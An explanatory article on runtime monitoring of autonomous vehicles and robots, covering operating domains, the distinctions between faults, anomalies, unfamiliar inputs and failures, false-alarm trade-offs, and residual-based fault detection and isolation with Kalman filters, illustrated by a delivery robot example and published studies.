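# Runtime monitoring of autonomous vehicles and robots: detecting unexpected conditions and faults, and judging the detectors

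## What a runtime monitor is

A runtime monitor is a component that watches an autonomous vehicle or robot during operation and raises an alarm when something is wrong or unexpected. The problem may be outside the machine, such as a snowstorm when the car was designed for clear weather, or inside it, such as a sensor that stops working. The alarm triggers a fallback, in which the vehicle slows, stops, or hands control to a person. Engineers also call such components safety kernels, safety bags, or emergency layers, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats them all as safety monitors. Monitors have become more necessary now that neural networks interpret camera images. A network learns from examples, so nobody has written down the exact conditions under which it works, and it can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

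### The parts of an autonomous system

Driving software is usually a chain of stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out in their classical order. Sensing collects raw measurements: camera images, distances from radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder), how far each wheel has turned from wheel encoders, and acceleration and rotation from inertial units. Perception turns those measurements into a description of the scene, including the drivable surface and nearby objects and their speeds. Planning uses that description to choose a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

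The difference between sensing and perception matters for a monitor because perception can fail even when sensing works. For example, a camera can deliver a flawless image of a pedestrian, and perception can still label the pedestrian as a post. *AROLA* (2026), a software architecture for small-scale racing cars, separates the two partly because this makes problems easier to diagnose.

In some newer systems, the boundaries between these stages are less clear. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys designs in which training links the stages and targets the final driving behaviour, which may leave a monitor fewer intermediate results to read. Modular software is still the most common kind, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the chain remains a reasonable starting point.

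A small delivery robot can serve as an example throughout. It drives along pavements on two powered wheels, each with its own encoder. A gyroscope measures how fast the body turns, and a camera faces forward. One morning there is fog, and the left encoder has begun to lose counts. The fog is a condition of the environment, while the encoder fault is a state of the robot. A signal that reveals one may reveal nothing about the other. Each problem also makes the other worse. In clear air the robot could use landmarks in the camera image to correct its position estimate, but in fog it has to rely more on its wheel encoders, including the faulty one.

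### Where the monitor sits

A monitor runs alongside the chain and can take data from it at almost any point. Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors of learned perception by where they take this data. Some are part of the network, which learns to give a measure of trust with each answer. Others are separate components that read the network's input, internal activity or output, or compare its output with data from another sensor.

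Older safety monitors mostly watched the system's decisions and assumed its description of the scene was correct. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can express that requirement as a simple comparison of the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. With a camera image, no simple rule about pixel values separates a pedestrian from a post, so the monitor has to watch the perception network, which is harder.

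One system can carry several monitors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors that run in sequence around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Before the network runs, one monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, and another checks whether the image looks like the training images. After the network processes the image, the third monitor examines the network's internal values. An image that fails an early check never reaches the network, which saves computation.

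A monitor is of little use if it fails together with the system it watches, which is one reason designers keep monitors simple. Adding sensors gives only limited protection against such shared failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots that act in the physical world, points out that several sensors may share a clock, a processor or a power supply. If a faulty clock timestamps the readings of both the encoder and the gyroscope, the two may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

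### From signal to fallback

A monitor reads signals, computes a numerical score from them, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The alarm starts the fallback.

For the failing encoder, the score can be the difference between the turn rate calculated from the wheel encoders and the rate measured by the gyroscope. In an invented example, a robot drives straight ahead at 1 metre per second, but its left encoder loses a fifth of its counts. The encoders therefore register 1.0 metre per second on the right and 0.8 on the left. If the wheels are half a metre apart, this implies a left turn of (1.0 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. The gyroscope measures no turn, so the score is 0.4, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.1 raises an alarm. A broken gyroscope could produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't identify the faulty sensor.

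Detecting fog requires a different score. For their check on the runway images, Dario and colleagues compute four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to the spread of each property over the training images and place cut-offs at its extremes, for instance at the outermost 1 percent. The alarm goes off if any of the four properties falls outside its accepted range. Fog washes out the edges in a picture of a street, so this kind of check should catch thick fog, though perhaps not thin mist.

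The thresholds in that design come from the training images. When a score depends on a learned component, it is safer to set the threshold using calibration data (recorded runs kept out of training), because the component tends to perform better on its training examples than it will in deployment.

An alarm has no effect unless something responds to it. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for learned perception stop at raising the alarm and do not discuss what the system should do next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to record, for each monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the delivery robot in fog, designers might write that the camera must be able to detect obstacles 20 metres ahead, the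 monitor checks the amount of edges in every frame, the robot must slow to a crawl within a second of the alarm, and a remote operator decides when it may speed up again. Other problems may need different fallbacks, since stopping is not always safe.

Monitoring seems to be simpler in practice than in research. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed practitioners and received 34 answers to its question on monitoring. The most common method was checking the values and ranges of variables (29 percent), followed by monitoring requirements (21 percent). The most common response to a violation was notifying a human operator (30 percent). With so few respondents, these percentages are only a rough guide.

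### How monitoring differs from testing and from planning

Before release, developers test a system on recorded or simulated cases with known answers. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, explain that the results do not automatically carry over to operation because the training and test data usually come from the same dataset and so resemble each other. A good test score therefore predicts good performance only to the extent that operating conditions resemble the dataset. Collecting more cases cannot fully solve this because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes, nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

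Testing also evaluates a design, whereas a monitor checks one particular machine as it runs. Testing could not have shown that this robot's left encoder would begin to fail this morning. However, nobody supplies the correct label for each image during operation, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

The line between monitoring and planning is less clear. After each action, many robots update their picture of the world and compute a new plan if the result is not the expected one. A planner can also schedule checks, such as a look at the gripper to confirm that it holds the object. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, acknowledge that people often call these checks monitoring too. They reserve the word for a separate mechanism that the planner does not invoke, such as code that detects that an action is stuck or taking too long,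 halts it and triggers a new plan. ROSPlan, an influential planning framework that they review, supplies the interfaces for such a mechanism, but users must write the monitoring themselves.

The narrower usage is more helpful here. Suppose a rubbish bin blocks the pavement. In clear weather, perception includes the bin in its description of the scene and the planner routes around it, so no alarm is needed. In fog, perception may miss the bin, and the planner then works from a description of an empty pavement. A path straight through the bin is consistent with that description, so a check that compares the plan with the description will pass. Only a component that uses other evidence, such as the state of the image itself, can raise the alarm.

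### The operating domain

A vehicle's or robot's surroundings count as wrong or unexpected when they fall outside its operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Standards use the term "operational design domain". The usual definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* quotes, covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The operating domain began as a written description. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), recent research increasingly uses it in the running vehicle's monitoring and fallback decisions.

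The domain of Dario and colleagues' runway detector has four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be entirely visible in the image. The aircraft must be within the approach cone of exactly one runway, which limits its distance, path angles, roll, pitch and yaw. It must be clear daylight with no fog or rain.

Yet their monitor for the domain checks only the cone. The images come with the aircraft's position and attitude but no record of the weather, so when Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the pictures, this monitor could not detect it. A monitor can check a limit only if a sensor measures the quantity concerned. They also found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64 percent, lay inside the cone, and they discarded the rest before training. Training data can fall outside the operating domain, so engineers have to align the two deliberately.

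*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks detecting an exit from the domain into steps that can each fail. The vehicle must classify the current conditions correctly, for instance by recognising heavy snowfall. It must then compare the observed conditions with the permitted ones, register the exit, and carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a state of minimal risk.

Outside the domain, engineers no longer have grounds for expecting the system to work, but its performance may not drop and it is not necessarily in danger. Things can also go wrong inside the domain. If the delivery robot's domain is "pavements in one district, by day, with at least 30 metres of visibility", the fog takes the robot out of it. The failing encoder does not, because it changes the robot and not the street. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a wider domain for robots that includes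 their configuration, tools and loads, arguing that a label such as "indoor operation" omits too much that affects risk. Even with this wider domain, the robot needs one monitor for its surroundings and another for its own health.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
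| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

If engineers lower the threshold, the monitor misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, so they need a better score to reduce both kinds of error at once.

Dario and colleagues measure the monitor's errors by their consequences. Their residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor lets through, and their availability cost is the proportion of safe ones that it rejects. They count an image as dangerous if the network overlooks the runway or marks one where there is none. This choice affects both measures, because a foggy image on which the network happens to succeed counts as safe, and an alarm on it counts as false.

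Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem, because a monitor makes so many decisions. If the delivery robot checks its sensors ten times a second over an eight-hour day, it makes 288,000 checks. A false alarm on one check in ten thousand would mean about 29 false alarms a day. If the robot stops in the street each time, it will deliver very little, and its operators will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

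### Where the idea comes from

Comparing the encoder with the gyroscope is a kind of fault detection that comes from industrial control, where engineers check the readings from a plant against a model of how the plant should behave. In robotics, monitoring developed from planning instead. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a program that did this for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. For each step of a plan, the program worked out the smallest set of facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every action, it checked these sets backwards from the end of the plan and resumed at the latest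 step whose set held. It could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed, and if no set held, it called for a new plan. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, developed execution monitoring and replanning further, but assumed that the monitor receives new information as ready-made logical statements. Monitors of perception now have to address the problem of getting from a camera image to a reliable statement.

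Spacecraft needed both kinds of monitoring, since help from the ground is slow to arrive. In May 1999 NASA gave control of its Deep Space 1 probe to Remote Agent, software that combined planning with fault diagnosis. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists four simulated failures that the software handled: a camera stuck on, a failed electronics unit, a failed sensor and a thruster stuck off. It correctly traced the sensor failure to the sensor itself rather than to the device being measured. Less than a day into the test, there was also an unplanned failure. Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine when it should have, because of a timing error between two parts of the program that had never shown up in about 3,000 runs on the ground. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the experiment team detected the anomaly, though JPL credits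 the software with supplying a list of possible causes afterwards.

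## Faults, anomalies, unfamiliar inputs and failures

Remote Agent's software already had a timing error before it flew in space, but it behaved correctly and the error did no harm until the flight. "Something is wrong" is similarly ambiguous in runtime monitoring, where it can mean at least four things: a part has a fault, an anomaly has occurred, a learned component has received an input unlike its training data, or the system has failed. A monitor that detects one of these perfectly may still miss the other three.

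### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary comes from dependability theory, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computing system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

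Suppose a cracked disc makes the delivery robot's left encoder lose counts. The crack is the fault. Once the wheel turns, the robot's estimate of its heading drifts, and this wrong estimate is the error. If the robot steers off the pavement as a result, it has failed. While the robot stands still, the crack produces no wrong values, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. A fault becomes active when it produces an error, and most faults inside a system alternate between dormant and active.

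An error does not always cause a failure. Another component may compensate for the wrong value, whether or not the designers intended it to. The system may also overwrite the value before using it, or never use it.

The chain from fault to failure repeats at every level of a system. When an encoder miscounts, the encoder has failed, and its failure is a fault in the robot. A perception network that labels a pedestrian as a post has also failed, but if the vehicle brakes anyway, the vehicle has not failed. People who disagree over whether an event was a fault or a failure may have different systems in mind.

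Avižienis and colleagues define a fault very broadly, as whatever caused an error, so every failure has a fault by definition. They place the fault in the specification when a system meets it but is still unacceptable to its users. They accept that failures can therefore be disputable, and that people may recognise one only by its consequences. This definition suits an accident investigator, who works backwards from the failure, but it gives the designer of a monitor little to look for. A more practical definition limits faults to defects in particular parts, such as a dead sensor or a software bug, so a system can fail without any fault.

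### What counts as an anomaly

The definition of "anomaly" is less settled. Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to September 2022 in *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions* and found that roboticists apply the word to very different things. Examples include a car or a blanket in the view of a surveillance drone flying over soil and bushes, an extra load on a robot's joint, and a person lying on the floor and breathing when a care robot makes its rounds. Some researchers use "anomaly" for a fault that nobody has met before, while others treat anomalies as symptoms of faults.

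To bring these uses together, Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues define an anomaly as a deviation from the expected behaviour, performance or state of a robot and its environment, which may affect the mission's objectives, safety or efficiency. A fault can cause an anomaly, but so can a change in the surroundings when every part of the robot is working. Their example of a harmless anomaly is a robot with a learned motion planner that takes a path it has never taken before and reaches its goal in about the usual time.

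The word "expected" in this definition is ambiguous, since it could mean what engineers require or what usually happens. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues tie it to the robot's design, control algorithms and mission constraints, which sounds like a requirement. Yet many of the detectors in their review learn what is usual from recorded data and flag departures from it. A robot that drops one object in three falls short of its engineers' requirements, but a detector trained on recordings of that robot would treat dropping as normal. Since such detectors compute how usual something is, it seems clearer to define an anomaly as a departure from what is usual, whatever the cause and whether or not harm follows.

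### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train a learned component. If the training examples are treated as draws from a probability distribution, such an input is unlikely to have come from that distribution. A photograph of a snowy street may therefore be out-of-distribution for one network but not for another, depending on their training data.

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between input and correct answer, p(y | x), stays the same. A network trained on daytime images faces this kind of shift at night, when a pedestrian looks different but should still be labelled a pedestrian. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, as a drone's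 motors wear out, the same command no longer produces the same movement, and a learned model of the drone's motion becomes wrong.

The worn motors are also a fault, so the categories can overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras and loose sensor mountings as causes of covariate shift, along with rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated. An operator therefore can't tell from an alarm for unfamiliar images whether the cause is a fault that needs repair or bad weather.

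A network can misread an input that is inside the vehicle's operating domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. The detector may misread a Chinese sign, which is outside the domain. It may also misread a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because too few training images show it. It may misread another sign because the engineers chose training settings to maximise the network's overall score. Engineers would have to keep the vehicle out of China to prevent the first error, collect more images to prevent the second, and change the training to prevent the third.

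Engineers might permit light rain in the operating domain but happen to collect all their training images in dry weather. When light rain falls, a monitor that compares the weather with the permitted conditions raises no alarm, while one that compares camera images with the training images should raise one. Both are working correctly. Rain is hardly an anomaly, and engineers won't know whether the network will make mistakes in it until they test it in those conditions.

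### Hard cases

The table shows how the four notions apply to this case and five others. It uses "fault" in the narrower sense and "anomaly" to mean a departure from what is normal.

| Case | Fault | Anomaly | Unfamiliar input | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in code that has not yet run | Yes | No | No | No |
| A dead rear camera whose images nothing uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A carnival float passing harmlessly in the next lane | No | Yes | Yes | No |
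| Rain that the domain permits but the training images lack | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A robot arm that misses a block in a task from its training | No | No | No | Yes |
| A lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights | No | Yes | Only the combination | Yes, if the car stops for them |

None of the four notions implies another, because for any two columns, some row has a yes in the first and a no in the second, and another row has the reverse. An alarm can still be useful when there is no failure. The dead rear camera is harmless now, but the robot may need it later to back out of a blocked alley.

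The robot arm comes from an experiment by Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. The simulated arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls under the control of CLIPort, a policy trained on demonstrations of this and other tasks. Even with nothing else on the table, it failed in about 30 percent of attempts, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for empty space. No part was broken, and the policy had trained on scenes of this kind. Under the broad definition of Avižienis and colleagues, the policy itself contains a fault, but that definition doesn't identify anything a monitor could measure.

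The lorry example is real. Elhafsi and colleagues recount that Tesla cars have disengaged their automated driving because of a lorry carrying traffic lights that were out of use. Perception arguably made no mistake, since the objects were traffic lights. Each element of the scene was ordinary but the combination was odd, which Elhafsi and colleagues call a semantic anomaly. They reproduced the scene in a driving simulator, along with others that had stop signs on billboards or strange objects in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. They report that the simulated car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions.

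Elhafsi and colleagues then compared three monitors. The first turned each camera image into a list of objects and asked a language model, text-davinci-003, whether anything in the list might confuse the car. The second, SCOD, estimated the uncertainty in the object detector's output. The third used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features were from those of ordinary driving. In a separate test on ordinary scenes, they checked whether the same monitors flagged real mistakes by the object detector.

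| Share caught | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a lorry | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Stop signs on billboards | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Strange objects | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| Mistakes by the object detector | 9% | 80% | 39% |
| False alarms in the test on mistakes | 42% | 46% | 55% |

The language model was best at detecting odd scenes, most of which SCOD missed. SCOD was good at finding perception mistakes, but the language model was useless for this. The distance measure did worse than chance on these mistakes, since it raised alarms more often when the object detector was right than when it was wrong.

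The catch rates for odd scenes are flattering because a single alarm at any time while the object was in view counted as a catch, whereas Elhafsi and colleagues counted false alarms observation by observation. The language model raised a false alarm on 46 percent of observations in ordinary traffic-light scenes, so some of its catches may have been luck. Much of the problem came from errors in the list of objects. With a correct list, the model caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate in those scenes fell to 15 percent. SCOD's 63 percent also needs a caveat, because the object detector often failed to recognise the truck, which gave SCOD a perception mistake to find. The language model is now old, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied the same approach to several newer ones.

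### The argument against detecting unfamiliar inputs

If unfamiliar inputs and failures can occur without each other, a monitor's designer has to choose which to detect. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that much research on monitoring neural networks has wrongly chosen unfamiliar inputs.

1. A monitor's purpose is to stop a network's wrong answers before the rest of the system acts on them.
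2. Researchers detect unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for this, in the belief that a network knows what its training data contain.
3. The substitute has no clear boundary, so each researcher must decide what counts as unfamiliar.
4. Even with a clear boundary, the network would get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.
5. Researchers can measure directly how many wrong answers a monitor catches, because their test images come with correct labels.
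6. They should therefore judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch.

The contrast is easy to state formally. Let f(x) be the network's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor accepts exactly the inputs in D_f. The ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs accepts any input from the training distribution, regardless of f. If engineers replace the network with a better one, the ideal monitor should reject fewer inputs, but the ideal detector still rejects the same ones.

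The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is unclear. Guérin and colleagues showed this by brightening the test images of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the brightness factor from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. Nothing in this decline marks the point at which the images become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

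The fourth premise has one exception: an input that shows a new class of object always leads to an error. For example, a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog" cannot be right about a picture of a frog. Such a network can still make errors on familiar inputs.

### How many errors a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues then measured how much the two targets differ. They treated three sets of labelled images as familiar and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered almost invisibly to make a network fail. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios.

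The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and count how many of the network's errors it caught. Even on new classes, which should suit such a detector best, the median share of errors it caught across scenarios was below 93 percent. It missed a larger share on the altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

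The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects an input if its internal features fall outside the range of the training examples. It caught the most errors of the six but was not the best at catching unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues also found that leaving the network's mistakes out of the monitor's training data helps. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those mistakes as safe. When they left such images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77 percent of errors on average instead of 75 percent, with almost no extra false alarms.

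The 7 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 500 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes. The perfect detector catches the 10,000 errors on new images but misses the 500 on familiar ones, about 5 percent of all errors. If the test adds only 100 new images, the detector still misses 500 errors, but they are now 83 percent of the total. A robot that works mostly in familiar places will meet few new images, so the experiment may understate the problem for robots. But it tested only classifiers of small pictures, and no robot or vehicle acted on their answers.

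### From a network's errors to a robot's failures

Sinha and colleagues want a robot's monitors to judge whether the whole system is about to perform poorly, not only whether its network is making errors. They agree that a network can do badly on rare inputs even when training and operating conditions match exactly, but they focus more on the consequences of errors. In their example, a delivery drone overlooks a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, which is much less likely to cause a collision than overlooking a nearby tree. The number of errors in a row also matters, since a drone may tolerate an occasional miss but not a long run of them. Sinha and colleagues still regard checking for unfamiliar inputs as an important first step, so their position is milder than that of Guérin and colleagues.

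The lorry example strengthens their case. A perfect monitor of perception errors would raise no alarm, because perception correctly reports traffic lights, yet the car would still stop. Guérin and colleagues object that unfamiliarity is only a substitute for what matters. The same objection applies to their own target, the network's errors, once the network is part of a vehicle.

Later work has adopted and altered Guérin and colleagues' idea of model scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) keeps the original definition. Dario and colleagues relax it to the inputs on which a network is acceptably accurate, which makes sense for a runway detector whose estimated positions will never be exactly right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the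 features on which its final stage relies. A monitor could check this during a flight, whereas the original definition requires the correct answer, which is not available then. But the answer might still be wrong when the features are present, so this check too is a substitute for knowing whether the answer is correct.

### Conditions that nobody has labelled

The fifth premise, that errors are easy to count, is the most questionable. It holds for labelled test images, but there are no images or labels for conditions that nobody has recorded. A monitor's success at catching known errors may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in those conditions. When the delivery robot first encounters snow, the only sign of trouble may be that the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data.

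Guérin and colleagues can accept much of this. They present the two targets as ways of evaluating monitors, and say that the monitors work in much the same way, learning what is safe from the network's training data without examples of unsafe inputs. They even recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection. They object to using unfamiliarity as the standard of success, so a monitor could still use it as a signal.

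Researchers still disagree about what to do when the robot enters the snow and its network happens to answer correctly. Guérin and colleagues would count an alarm as false. Hodge and colleagues start from safety assurance, where engineers must justify in advance the claim that a system is safe, and such claims hold only for the conditions they cover. If no evidence covers snow, a correct answer gives little reason to trust the next one, and slowing down is reasonable even though nothing has gone wrong yet. This seems right where an error could injure someone, though the robot will make some needless stops.

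Research on language models offers some evidence that detecting unfamiliar inputs helps catch unforeseen failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that monitors often missed kinds of failure absent from their training, and that adding detectors of unfamiliar inputs could help catch them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many out-of-distribution detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure the network's uncertainty, which can also be high for a familiar but ambiguous picture, such as a person half hidden behind a tree. Others measure the distance between internal features, which can also be large for a familiar input. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Even a perfect measure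 of unfamiliarity would not have caught the robot arm's failures, because the arm failed three times in ten on a task from its own training. A monitor for that arm would have to look for signs of coming failure in how the arm moves.

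## Detecting faults by comparing prediction with measurement

Hardware is easier to monitor than a learned policy, because physical laws link its measurements to one another. For example, unless the wheels slip, the speeds of a robot's two wheels determine how fast its body turns, so a monitor can predict the gyroscope reading from the wheel encoders. Model-based fault detection uses links like this to predict a measurement, and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than noise would explain.

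### From prediction to alarm

Suppose the delivery robot is turning gently left while its left encoder loses counts.

1. The monitor makes a prediction. The encoders register 1.09 metres per second on the right and 0.94 on the left, and the wheels are half a metre apart, so the gyroscope should read (1.09 − 0.94) / 0.5 = 0.30 radians per second.
2. It computes the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and the measured value. The gyroscope reads 0.18, so the residual is 0.12.
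3. It divides the residual by its expected spread. Both sensors are noisy, so the residual varies even in a healthy robot. If recorded drives show a standard deviation of 0.03, the normalised residual is 0.12 / 0.03 = 4.
4. It compares the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the monitor raises an alarm.

The left wheel was really moving at 1.00 metre per second, so its encoder had lost 6 percent of its counts.

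Dividing by the spread lets engineers work out the false alarm rate in advance. If the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a healthy robot's normalised residual is above 3 or below −3 in 0.27 percent of samples. At 10 samples a second, a threshold of 3 therefore gives about 97 false alarms an hour. A threshold of 4 would cut them to about two an hour. But the encoder fault above, whose normalised residual averages 4, would then trigger an alarm in only half of the samples, compared with 84 percent at a threshold of 3. Real noise often has more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts, which makes the false alarm rate higher than calculated. Designers therefore often wait for several large residuals in a row before declaring a fault.

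The same defect is harder to detect when the robot moves slowly. At half the speed, losing 6 percent of the counts shifts the residual by only 0.06, a normalised value of 2, so about one sample in six exceeds the threshold of 3.

### The Kalman filter's residual

A robot usually has to estimate several quantities at once, such as its position, heading and speed, from several sensors. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter. It repeatedly predicts the robot's next state from a model of its motion, predicts what the sensors should read in that state, and uses the difference between the predicted and actual readings to correct its estimate. The filter already computes this difference, called the residual, so a monitor can use it with almost no extra computation.

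*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

ỹ = y − C x̂

S = C P Cᵀ + R

d = ỹᵀ S⁻¹ ỹ

Here y is the list of measurements, x̂ is the predicted state, and the matrix C converts a state into the readings it should produce. The residual ỹ is also called the "innovation". The matrix P describes the uncertainty of the predicted state and R describes the sensor noise, so S is the spread they are expected to produce in the residual. The score d is the squared residual measured in units of that spread. For a single measurement, d is the square of the normalised residual. In the robot example it is 0.12² / 0.03² = 16, which is above the threshold of 3² = 9.

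If the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, d follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements. Its mean is n and its variance is 2n, as *IMU-Free Body-Frame State Estimation with Sparse Scene Flow for Quadcopters* (2026) states. Engineers choose a false alarm rate and look up the matching threshold for d. *FusionCore* (2026), a Kalman filter for the robot software framework ROS 2, uses 11.34 for a wheel-speed measurement with three components, and 99 percent of healthy readings should stay below that value. For GPS positions it uses 16.27, the 99.9 percent threshold.

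Rejecting one healthy encoder reading in a hundred does little harm in *FusionCore*, which only skips the reading and waits a moment for the next. An alarm that stops the robot needs a threshold that healthy readings cross far less often.

The test also depends on an accurate S. If engineers overstate the sensor noise, d stays small and the monitor misses faults. If they understate it, healthy readings fail the test. Engineers can check S on recorded runs. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026), which adds learned corrections to a Kalman filter, reports such a check over 1,500 test trajectories of a simple vehicle. With two degrees of freedom, d should average 2, and it averaged 1.945. The 99 percent threshold was above 99.12 percent of the values.

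According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a filter can respond to a sensor that keeps failing the test by raising that sensor's assumed noise, so that its readings count for less. If the error looks like a constant bias or a wrong scale, the filter can instead estimate the error as an additional unknown. A robot could then keep using an encoder that consistently loses 6 percent of its counts. The textbook's example of a sensor that fails the test is a working camera in a storm, whose measurements fail intermittently while the radar's pass.

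### Which part is faulty

Either the encoders or the gyroscope could be wrong, so locating the faulty part, called fault isolation, needs more comparisons. Suppose the robot also estimates its turn rate from the camera by tracking how the scene shifts between frames. The monitor can then compute three residuals, and each fault changes them in a different pattern. In the table, left turns are positive, and "large" means large in either direction.

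| Residual | Left encoder loses counts | Right encoder loses counts | Gyroscope fault | Camera fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders minus gyroscope | Positive | Negative | Large | Near zero |
| Encoders minus camera | Positive | Negative | Near zero | Large |
| Gyroscope minus camera | Near zero | Near zero | Large | Large |

The monitor looks for the column that matches the residuals it observes. In clear weather, the residuals from the failing left encoder match only the left encoder's column. In fog, the camera's estimate is useless and only one residual remains. A positive value fits both a left encoder fault and a gyroscope fault, so the monitor can still detect a fault but can't tell which of the two it is.

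Engineers cannot always design residuals with such distinct patterns. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) compared three methods on a system with three possible faults. Two of the methods produced a separate residual for each fault. The third, sliding-mode estimation, produced one residual that responded to two faults, so an alarm from it would narrow the cause only to those two.

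Writing out the whole table is laborious for a machine with many parts. Each large residual can instead be treated as a conflict, meaning that at least one of the parts involved must be faulty. *Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models* (Mitrevski and Plöger, 2023) uses an established algorithm that searches for sets of faulty parts that would explain every conflict. The failing encoder creates one conflict between the encoders and the gyroscope and another between the encoders and the camera. A fault in the encoders would explain both conflicts. Simultaneous faults in the gyroscope and the camera would also explain them, but a single fault is usually more likely.

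### Equations, data and expert knowledge

Engineers can also learn the prediction from recorded data, or replace it with an expert's description of how the system should behave, instead of deriving it from equations. In *On fault detection and diagnosis in robotic systems*, Khalastchi and Kalech (2018) survey approaches to fault detection and match them to the characteristics of robots. They summarise the survey in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (2019) and name four characteristics that make fault detection harder: generality of use, autonomy, complexity and interaction with the environment. Autonomy is a difficulty for the Mars rover Curiosity, for example, because communication with Earth can take up to 22 minutes. The detector must therefore run on the rover, leave computing power for the mission, and depend on sensors that may be faulty.

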